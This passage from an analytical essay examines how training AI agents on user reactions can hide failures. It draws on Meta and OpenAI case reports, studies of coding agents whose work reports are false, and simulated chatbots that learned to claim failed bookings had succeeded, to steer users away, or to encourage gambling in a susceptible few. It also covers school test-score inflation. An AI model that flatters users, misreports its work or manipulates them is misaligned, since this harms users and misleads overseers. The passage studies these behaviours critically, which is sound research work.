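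The team then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a Love reaction. To test it, they scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the changes in Love reactions measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. Meta had not directly optimized any of the ten versions for Love reactions, so the result showed only that the reward model worked before any chatbot was trained on its scores.

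Next, the team trained three otherwise identical versions with different weights on predicted Love, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted chance of Love | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
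| Actual Love reactions, against baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predictor still tracked reactions after training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, and actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, although the margin of error on the 9.7% runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. Han and colleagues had generally found reactions and helpfulness to be positively correlated, but the versions that earned more hearts scored about 4% and 16% lower on helpfulness. A team that validated its predictor again after training would have found that it still worked, and would have missed the drop in helpfulness.

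People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version also repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

The goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages by 2.1 percentage points increases hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone that the team noticed when reading replies. If Meta had only filtered out the farewells, most of the change would have remained.

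Percentage changes in helpfulness scores are a poor guide to how much helpfulness was lost, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Meta trained its helpfulness model with a method that converts the difference d between two replies' scores into a predicted probability, 1/(1 + e^−d), that annotators prefer the higher-scoring reply. The aggressive version's average drop of 0.25 corresponds to a 56% predicted preference for the baseline's reply, and the moderate version's drop of 0.07 corresponds to 52%.

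The helpfulness score is not an independent check either, because all three versions were trained on it. The baseline put 70% of its weight on helpfulness and the aggressive version only 54%, so the baseline may lead partly because it trained harder on helpfulness. Han and colleagues attribute the decline in helpfulness to a limited optimization budget. A fourth version, with the extra weight on an objective that doesn't conflict with helpfulness, would have helped to separate the effect of that limit from any direct conflict between hearts and helpfulness.

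Meta found the hacking by reading replies and counting words, which Han and colleagues say does not scale. They also found that the Love predictor was bad at telling factual from non-factual replies. The predictor could therefore have missed a rise in cheerful but false answers.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.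 Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

OpenAI then used the same kind of data to judge the result. Its small A/B tests, which measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, suggested that users liked the new version. But a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on that measure whether or not it has become more useful. Offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used for deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

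The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, gives a harsher account than OpenAI's. It reports that a candidate called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was sycophantic. OpenAI says sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Both accounts agree that people inside the company had misgivings and that the company gave more weight to the usage data.

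The disagreement affects which remedy might work. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If HH won because people came back more often, a longer time horizon may not be enough, because flattery could also raise user retention. OpenAI's later commitments address this problem more directly. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

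Public ridicule helped expose the update. Willison (2025) cites a Reddit user who reported that ChatGPT had called a deliberately absurd business idea genius and encouraged them to put $30,000 into it. OpenAI says its monitoring of early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear by the Sunday after the rollout, but it does not say whether the thumbs ratings ever turned negative. They may not have, since someone who enjoys a compliment has no reason to give it a thumbs-down. The pattern was easier to see once people compared their conversations in public, and milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

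### Company reports from 2026

Meta has since described a case in which live users did expose a faulty reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, measured in A/B tests, but the main reward in training came from a model of annotators' preferences. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

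Engagement could reveal the problem because it wasn't the reward. But Meta judged each version by engagement, so although the test could show that users found version 12 less engaging, it couldn't show whether any version was good for them. The team now aims to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65% and treats a wide gap between its two reward models as a warning.

Nie and colleagues also tried models that predict user reactions directly, and judged them unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the models scored wordy answers higher than questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image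 generation, so a model could score well by recognizing the type. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. Meta still uses two of them to help rank candidate replies for training data, so the reactions they predict remain target signals.

Composer had started asking too many clarifying questions, whereas training on the reactions Meta studied would have led to too few. A monitoring team therefore can't predict which way a behaviour will drift just from knowing that a company trains on user reactions.

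The best evidence in favour of training on reactions comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team collected conversations between a coding assistant and Alibaba's senior engineers, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team trained the agent directly on the labelled conversations, making work that drew positive replies more likely and work that drew negative ones less likely. It chose not to train a reward model on the labels, reasoning that a stronger agent would exploit the gap between such a model and what users want.

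Agents trained this way solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, compared with 54.2% for agents given ordinary training on the same conversations. On an internal benchmark, they solved 28.1% compared with 14.8%. These benchmarks check whether the agent completes the task, so the gains can't come from pleasing users. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the comparison uses the best checkpoint from each method.

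The Qwen team's labelling may have helped. The team told its labelling model to choose "neutral" when in doubt, whereas Cursor's scorer counts moving on as satisfaction. The preference part of Qwen's training ignores neutral replies, so an overlooked failure is less likely to get a positive reward, although the agent still learns from it by ordinary imitation. *The Verification Horizon* does not report whether engineers' complaints identified failures as well after this training as before.

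OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes another case, in which training rewarded style rather than user reactions. It traces the models' growing use of the word "goblin" to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of all other responses. A feedback loop in training had also spread the word to other modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI could find the source because the word was so much more common in one personality's responses than in the rest. A company that trains every version of its agent on the same user reactions has no such comparison group.

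### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of these reports compares how well user reactions separated good work from bad before and after training on them. To make that comparison, a company would need to have sessions with verified outcomes from both periods and to report how often users reacted to the failures and to the successes in each.

Companies have published other kinds of comparisons. Meta's correlation of 0.95 is between a predictor and hearts, and its test after training compares hearts with a score that was itself a training target. Cursor has compared models' results on CursorBench, its internal test suite, with an online measure of user reactions. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that the suite draws on committed code traced back to the agent requests that produced it. Cursor's comparison may show whether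 reactions and test results rank different models alike, but not whether they still agree after a company trains one of those models on the reactions.

Amplitude came closer by comparing session outcomes with user retention, but it did not report training the agent on that signal, so there is no measurement from after training to compare with the first.

As in the earlier worked example, the 28% rise in Tab's acceptance rate could mean that the accepted code was more often correct or that its faults were harder to spot.

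## Failures the user cannot see

Even without a before-and-after comparison, there is a general argument that training on user reactions leaves behind faults that are hard to spot. It has three premises:

1. A user's reaction carries only what the user knows about the work.
2. Agents do more and more of their work where users don't look.
3. Training on reactions removes the failures that draw complaints.

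If all three hold, reactions will miss a growing share of the remaining failures. This can happen even if the agent fails less often overall, as in case A of the earlier 1,000-session example.

### What a reaction can carry

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave the first premise a mathematical form. In their model, something happens (s), but the user sees only part of it (o) and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened. The user then judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard training on such judgements therefore maximizes

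G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

where G(s′) is the true value of each possibility s′. Two pieces of work that look the same to the user earn the same reward, however different they are.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs a graphics driver and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose that a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and that a user who sees no error is 80% confident that the installation worked. A failed installation then earns 0 if the error is visible and 0.8 if the agent hides it. They prove that when this kind of training produces an agent that falls short of the best possible one, the agent must make people overestimate its work more than the best agent would, give up some real value to make its work look good, or both.

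The problem disappears if users reason perfectly and know exactly how the agent tends to behave, because they would not trust a clean log from an agent they know hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is even less realistic when a company changes the agent every few hours.

*The Verification Horizon* is more optimistic. It calls the user "the most ideal verifier", because the person who set a task cares whether the agent has completed it. But a user can care about a result and still be unable to tell whether the agent achieved it. The users in that project were senior engineers, who could probably check more of the work than most people.

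In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Potts and Sudhof call all of these failures invisible, even when the user noticed the fault and left without mentioning it, so the 79% overstates the share of failures that users cannot see. Also, 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, which left no room for a written reaction. Among longer conversations that failed, 50% had no overt sign of a problem from the user. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, presumably because developers can run the code.

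### How closely users look

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) write that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, so the agent's own report becomes the main account of what it did. The researchers compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the agents' work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

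Agents that make such claims have often done real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. Another passed 225 tests but pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". But an inaccurate report doesn't always mean the task failed, since an agent can finish a job but miscount the files.

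How much a user can trust an agent's report of success depends on the model. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine current models long chains of programming tasks and graded every step, mostly with hidden tests. Steps that an agent reported as complete, with no shortcoming mentioned, failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The figures were 26% and 43% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose reports were therefore more informative, and 82% and 86% for Grok 4.7. A single failed check fails the whole step, so a real user might have been happy with some of the failed work.

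Many users check the agent's work, but even those who correct every fault they see can miss one in a file they never open. Baumann and colleagues sorted coding sessions by how the user behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent meticulously while keeping the same goal. This type was the most common even in vibe coding, at 36.7% of sessions.

The evidence that users check less and less is weaker, because none of these studies tracks how closely the same people check over time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) argues that more autonomous agents take more actions on their own, with wider effects that are harder for users to reverse or repair. This seems right, but the claim comes from classifying failures, not from measuring users' habits.

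### What training removes

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, breakdowns that drew pushback became less common over time. Among those that remained, a growing share involved agents misreporting their own work or violating developers' explicit constraints. This pattern is roughly what the argument implies, but the study can't confirm the argument because it counted only false reports that developers had caught. The decline could also have come from better models or more experienced users, without any training on user reactions.

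Potts and Sudhof looked for a trend by having four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. The drop in failures is informative, but the method nearly guaranteed that most of the remaining ones would count as invisible. No user replied to the new answers, so a failure had almost no way to count as visible.

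*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) offers more direct evidence that training changes behaviour the reward doesn't cover. In its experiments, customer-service agents trained on simulated shop tasks with a reward that checked only the final state of the database. Agents that trained with ideal simulated users learned to skip confirmation, and went ahead even when the user's "yes" got lost. A reward based on the user's reaction would have a similar gap wherever the user couldn't see what the agent had skipped.

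The third premise also doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because visible and invisible failures often have the same causes. An agent that learns to test its code before handing it over will make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The Qwen team's agents solved more benchmark tasks after training on engineers' reactions, which suggests this happens to some extent. The argument therefore doesn't show whether a company's hidden failures are rising or falling, but it does show that the company shouldn't rely on reactions to find out.

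### Finding out later

The strongest reply to the argument is that users keep learning about the work after their first reaction. They revert code that turns out to be broken, or ask for the same thing again.

Yang and colleagues collected nearly 300 cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the problem. In one of them, an agent said its fix ensured that certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Discoveries like this show up in logs. In the study, 139 of the 188 messages (74%) that first challenged a claim expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. But someone had discovered the problem in every case, so these cases can't show how many false claims go unchallenged.

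Waiting for the outcome can also improve training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from simulated customers. They scored each customer's decision by its true value to the customer: −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that met the requirement. When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the average true value fell below zero. For instance, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and true value rose.

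This is good evidence for delayed feedback when the person giving it eventually learns the outcome. A television buyer will probably find out about the resolution, but the developer of the online shop may never hear about the double discount, and the accountant who finds it may never have used the agent.

Delayed signals can also be ambiguous. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes someone who searched for "Conference poster layout", read an AI-written overview for 43 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". One version of a satisfaction model treated the second search as a sign that the overview wasn't what the user wanted, but the user said it was too verbose. This is a single case, but a repeated request to an agent could be as easy to misread. Other failures leave no delayed signal, since nobody can revert an email that an agent has already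 sent.

### The booking agent that reported false success

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training on ratings can produce hidden failures. They trained chatbots, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events with a tool that always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot soon learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of booking, or to keep asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

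Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Delayed signals could catch a false confirmation, because the traveller finds out at the hotel desk, but they would miss this new failure, because a user who has been talked out of a trip probably never realises they were steered.

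In another setting, users described problems such as gambling or heavy drinking, and as few as 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The chatbot learned to recognize that small group from background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved chatbots' scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. A company's average satisfaction score would not have revealed the problem either, because the users the chatbot harmed gave it good ratings.

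These experiments showed that ordinary training on ratings can produce such behaviour, but not how often this happens. Real booking tools usually work, and few real users resemble the simulated ones.

OpenAI's sycophantic update later brought a milder version of the problem into a real product. Shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that delaying feedback removes much of the incentive to deceive. Current agents also report false successes, but Zeng and colleagues didn't trace these to training on user reactions.

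### Retraining every night on thanks

Sirisilp Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026) follows such training for much longer. It uses two very small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each agent attempts 30 tasks a day, and each night a training program fine-tunes it on the attempts a judge has accepted. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, most lasting two weeks and the longest a year, and regularly tested the agents on a fixed set of tasks they never trained on.

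Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the average test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. In other runs, the judge was a separate model that was given the user's request and reaction but not the agent's work. Training never changed this model, so the agent couldn't alter how it judged.

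With the second version of the reader, the simulated users reacted more like real people. After the first night, three of its five agents collapsed to scores of 3 or below and mostly stopped buying anything. Each of the three had learned from one to three failures that ended in polite thanks. In one, a user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 and the agent bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt its top score.

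These users knew that the agent had failed, but the reader misread their reactions, so a better reader could help. The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of the five agents trained with it stayed fairly close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but notes that they learned from only about two attempts a day.

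Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, the share of failed attempts among an agent's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final test score. Kongsilp calls this "partly circular", because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a cleaner test because all the agents start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs judged by a reader, seven included a failed attempt among the first night's lessons. Six of those seven ended at 3 or below, and none of the other 13 ended that low.

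A better reader doesn't solve the problem in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The agent changes bookings and orders in a database, but the customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation. The third reader understood the customers correctly, yet in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the task.

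The larger model's test score fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days of learning from these conversations. When it learned only from true successes, its score still fell to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, where the model scored 2%, against 35% when it learned only from true successes.

### Did training make thanks less informative?

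Kongsilp's figures are closer to a before-and-after comparison than those in any company report. Before any learning, 14 of the reader's 34 approvals on τ²-bench (41%) followed a real success. During the larger model's training, 47 of 232 (20%) did.

Training on thanks may have made them less informative, but the agent's own decline could also explain the drop, since precision varies with the success rate:

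successes ÷ failures among approved conversations = (successes ÷ failures among all conversations) × (approval rate after successes ÷ approval rate after failures)

The left side fell from 14/20 to 47/185, a factor of about 2.8. If customers reacted as before, a fall in the agent's success rate from 25% to 11% would be enough to cause this. In one run the success rate fell much further, from 17% in the first five days to under 1% in days 21 to 25.

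The two samples also differ in other ways. The 292 conversations from before training appear to come from models of three sizes working on the test tasks, including telecom tasks that the agents never practised. The later approvals come from one model working on airline and retail practice tasks. So the drop in precision doesn't show that training changed how informative thanks are.

In the earlier sample, thanks were sometimes misleading even without any training on them. On retail tasks, the reader approved 50% of successes and 6% of failures. On airline tasks, it approved 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so an approval there was evidence that the agent had failed. One likely reason is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers rarely thank an agent for a refusal.

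All of these results come from tiny models and simulated users, with three to five runs in most conditions. Kongsilp designed the WebShop users, and the third reader's labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers conversation. The choice of simulated user can greatly affect results. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on similar customer-service tasks with different language models playing the user, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

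The collapses are also unlikely to carry over directly to a commercial agent. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and every customer thanks it, 90% of the rewards will still go to successes. But its failures will get the same reward, and the company won't be able to use the thanks to tell them apart.

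## Measures kept out of training

If users thank an agent even when it has failed, the company needs another measure of quality. The obvious candidate is a held-out measure, which the company uses neither to train the agent nor to choose between versions. Like the Chicago census in Campbell's example, it should stay informative because little depends on it. In practice, most measures influence the agent somehow, so a measure can be more or less held-out.

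### Degrees of separation

Suppose a company runs its own hidden tests on a sample of its coding agent's finished work. If the pass rate isn't part of the reward, training can't optimize it directly. But shipping whichever of 40 versions has the highest pass rate would still optimize for it, just as A/B testing can for edit persistence. The company could instead choose versions by other criteria and use the pass rate only when repairing the reward. But it would then keep the repairs that were followed by a higher pass rate and undo the others, so after a dozen rounds it would have fitted the reward to the tests.

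These uses differ in how much information can pass from the measure to the agent. A yes-or-no verdict on one repair carries at most one bit. Choosing the best of 40 versions carries at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, while a reward that marks each of 10,000 sessions as passed or failed can carry up to 10,000 bits. Keeping a measure out of the reward therefore removes most of the optimization pressure on it. But the bit count can understate the effect of a repair, because a whole training run then optimizes the agent for the repaired reward, including any errors that remain in it.

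Meta kept engagement out of the main reward for its character chatbots but used it to judge versions. Cursor repaired Composer's reward after tracking how often the agent made edits, so this measure has influenced the agent too. That was still a good use of the measure, because one that never affects a decision can't prevent failures. A company can keep several measures at different distances from training, act freely on the nearest and save the furthest for rare checks.

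### Auditing one school test with another

Researchers have studied this kind of separation longest in schools. In the 1990s, Kentucky tested its pupils with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). According to Education Week (1997), schools that exceeded their goals received cash rewards, and those with lagging scores risked probation or a state takeover. Researchers call a test with such consequences high-stakes.

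The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme, tests reading and mathematics with much less at stake. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) explain in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that trained consultants gave the test instead of classroom teachers, each pupil answered only a sample of the questions, and schools received no scores. Teachers therefore had little reason to coach pupils for it.

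If pupils have become better readers, their scores should rise on both the state test and NAEP, but if teachers have only drilled them for the state test, their NAEP scores should hardly change. To compare the two gains, researchers divide each by the standard deviation of pupils' scores on that test.

In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test, KIRIS, between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on the national test, NAEP. Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, told Education Week (2008) that this showed the state gains were "bogus". Kentucky's teachers seem to have doubted the gains too. Teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* attributed their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or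 skills.

Texas had an even more celebrated rise in scores. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state's test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the group of pupils. Klein and colleagues found NAEP gains of only 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the rest of the country. Fourth-grade mathematics scores did improve substantially on NAEP, by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, but they rose even more on the state test, so a target measure can exaggerate progress even when some of it is real.

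The gap between black and white pupils' scores was also shrinking on the state test, while on NAEP it had grown slightly. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half as large as on NAEP.

Klein and colleagues then gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools. Among individual pupils, state mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test. Correlations are usually higher between school averages because individual errors partly cancel out, and the researchers' own tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88 across schools. But the correlation between the two mathematics tests fell to 0.02 across schools. The state test could help tell pupils apart but not schools, just as complaints in the earlier invented example could flag failed sessions but not the worse version. Klein and colleagues caution that these 20 schools didn't represent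 the state.

Score inflation also occurred outside Kentucky and Texas. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable inflation in several states with quite different tests. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, put the gap between state and NAEP trends in Jacob's data at 0.08 standard deviations per two years, and report that an earlier study by Ho found the same gap across 26 states between 2003 and 2005. In their own data, from 2009 to 2024, state trends exceeded NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations per two years. Over a decade, this would add up to 0.25 standard deviations, about the same as the benefit to reading that Klein and colleagues cite for small classes in Tennessee.

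Newer data are more favorable to the high-stakes tests than the stories from the 1990s. Reardon and colleagues estimate that true two-year trends on state tests and NAEP correlate at 0.74 to 0.83, so state scores are still a good guide to which states are improving. NAEP's measured trends are also noisy. Their reliability is 0.45, meaning that less than half of their variation reflects real differences. NAEP typically samples about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in a state, whereas the state tests nearly everyone. In some cases, a suitably adjusted state trend predicts the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own measured trend does.

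An AI company with a small held-out sample and millions of logged reactions is in a similar position. It could use the sample to estimate the error in the reactions, then combine the two sources. It would have to keep updating that estimate, because the error may change over time. In the May 2026 version of *Two Watches*, the gap was about zero in 2011–13 and 0.085 in 2013–15, although the later period had only 26 comparisons.

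### Other explanations for the gap

Two tests may cover different material, so a gap between their results doesn't prove that either is wrong. If Kentucky's teachers taught what the state had decided to test, their pupils could have learned a great deal that NAEP didn't cover. In reply to this objection, Klein and colleagues question whether reading and mathematics in Texas could differ much from the same subjects elsewhere. Jacob tested the objection using individual questions from the Texas test and NAEP, and found that differences in skills and format explained the state test's larger gains for fourth-graders but not for eighth-graders.

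Even the fourth-grade result is only partly reassuring. A pupil who can answer a question in one format but not another has learned something, though probably less than the score suggests. For a similar reason, Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test to the curriculum doesn't prevent score inflation.

The American accounting exam offers a cleaner comparison, because its format changed while the content of its regulation section stayed almost the same. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, reports that the section's pass rate rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010. In 2011 the exam's administrators introduced a new computer format, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth that year before partly recovering in 2012. Tens of thousands of people sat the exam each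 quarter, so chance can't explain the drop. Neal attributes it to candidates having learned strategies for the old format that stopped working when the format changed.

Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't affect them. This would lower NAEP scores, but Klein and colleagues point out that it wouldn't distort gains as long as effort stayed about the same from year to year. Their argument is reasonable for a four-year comparison, but it would be weaker if pupils became tired of tests as states added more.

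Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that lax test security causes score inflation, whatever the stakes. In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, found that pupils in every state scored above the national average on commercial tests. School districts bought and ran these tests themselves, so staff could see the questions beforehand, reuse the same form for years and mark the answers. All but one of the tests had low stakes, meaning that no law attached consequences to the scores.

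This is a good argument against blaming formal rewards and sanctions alone. But Phelps also says that the scores mattered to administrators, who could advertise the gains as evidence of their own performance. They had a reason to inflate the scores even without a legal incentive, and lax security gave them the opportunity. Better security would also not stop teachers from drilling students on last year's style of question, because that needs no access to this year's test.

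Both explanations apply to agents. If an agent can read or edit the tests, the company has a security problem that it can address by restricting access. Restricting access won't be enough if the agent has learned to pass tests it has never seen without doing the task properly.

### Separate tests for measuring and for rewarding

Neal argues that no single test works well both for measuring pupils' learning and for rewarding their teachers, because the features that make a test a good measure also make it easy to coach pupils for.

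To compare pupils in 2011 with pupils in 2012, test developers need to know how difficult at least some of the 2012 questions are. They find out by repeating questions from an earlier test or trying out new ones in advance. In many systems, a fifth or more of the questions come from the previous year's test. Developers also want these repeated questions to represent the whole test, which makes old tests even better practice material.

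Test developers also favour questions that work consistently across pupils. If a style of question does well in trials, they write more like it. This makes scores more reliable, but it also makes the test more predictable. Koretz explained to Education Week (2008) that a teacher can inflate scores only by knowing something about the coming test, such as its content, format or scoring.

Neal therefore proposes two systems. A stable, low-stakes test would track what pupils know over time. A separate high-stakes test would determine teachers' rewards. These could be based on how similar pupils rank against each other on the same test, so scores from different years would not have to be comparable and developers could change the questions and formats freely.

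Training an agent also often requires only a ranking. Many reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt the same task several times, then reinforce the attempts that scored better than the rest. The scores don't have to be comparable from one month to the next. A company could therefore revise the reward as often as it liked and compare versions of the agent over the year using a fixed measure kept out of training.

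Neal makes an exception for screening. Applicants to graduate school practise for admission tests, but if the strongest applicants gain at least as much from practice as the others, the test still ranks them correctly. By the same logic, a company could still use an inflated usage signal to pick the best of several agents if training had inflated it equally for all of them. The company would need a held-out measure to know whether the inflation was equal.

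### Candidate measures for an agent

The double discount in the online shop is a useful test of what each kind of measure can find.

| Measure | When the result arrives | Would it find the double discount? | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests on the code | Minutes | Only if a test reloads the checkout page | The agent may have written or changed the tests |
| Later reverts | Days to months | Only after somebody notices the fault | The user who missed it at first may go on missing it |
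| Expert review | Hours to days | If the expert tries the checkout or follows the code closely | A reassuring summary from the agent |
| Long-run outcome, here the shop's accounts | Months | Probably, once the accountant checks the discounts | Prices, advertising and the season also affect income |

Reverts are the easiest of these measures to collect for a company that already logs user actions, but they are also the most similar to acceptance, because both depend on what the user notices. Tests run by the company are less similar, but they stop being an independent check if the company also trains the agent to pass them, as Cursor did with its synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5. Expert reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but they help only if the company listens. OpenAI, for example, launched its sycophantic update despite its testers' misgivings.

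The long-run outcome is closest to what the customer wanted, but it comes late and is hard to trace to one session. A simulation avoids both problems, because researchers can run a whole quarter in a short time and replay it with a single decision changed.

### The wholesale-buying simulation

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built such a simulation in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. An agent buys fresh produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning it reads the sales records and suppliers' offers and places orders. Many consequences are delayed. In some versions, for example, customers who receive short deliveries order less over the following weeks.

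Bansal and colleagues first trained an agent on one narrow skill, restocking onions. The reward scored each morning's decision separately by comparing it with a fixed buying rule. These scores rose reliably during training, but the value of the business over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to other simulated businesses. The paper does not report the size of the rise or the fall.

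The explanation was that the decisions affected one another. Products on the same truck share a minimum order, so the quantity of onions ordered affects the delivery fee for everything else. Stock left over today may spoil or need a discount later. The wholesaler also pays for regular orders and emergency purchases out of the same cash. The reward favoured large orders of a single product, and in some early prototypes the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter because it had no room.

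A usage signal that arrives within an hour of an edit has a similar limitation, because a developer may be right to like each of twenty edits and still end up with a program that is hard to maintain.

Bansal and colleagues changed the reward to compare profit at the end of the 90 days with the profit from an earlier run. The new reward accounted for delivery fees and spoiled stock, but it also turned the measure that had exposed the problem into the target. The researchers still kept separate businesses for training and evaluation. The agent trained on businesses 1 to 4, and the researchers used business 5 to develop the instructions and compare versions. They held back business 6 for a single final test.

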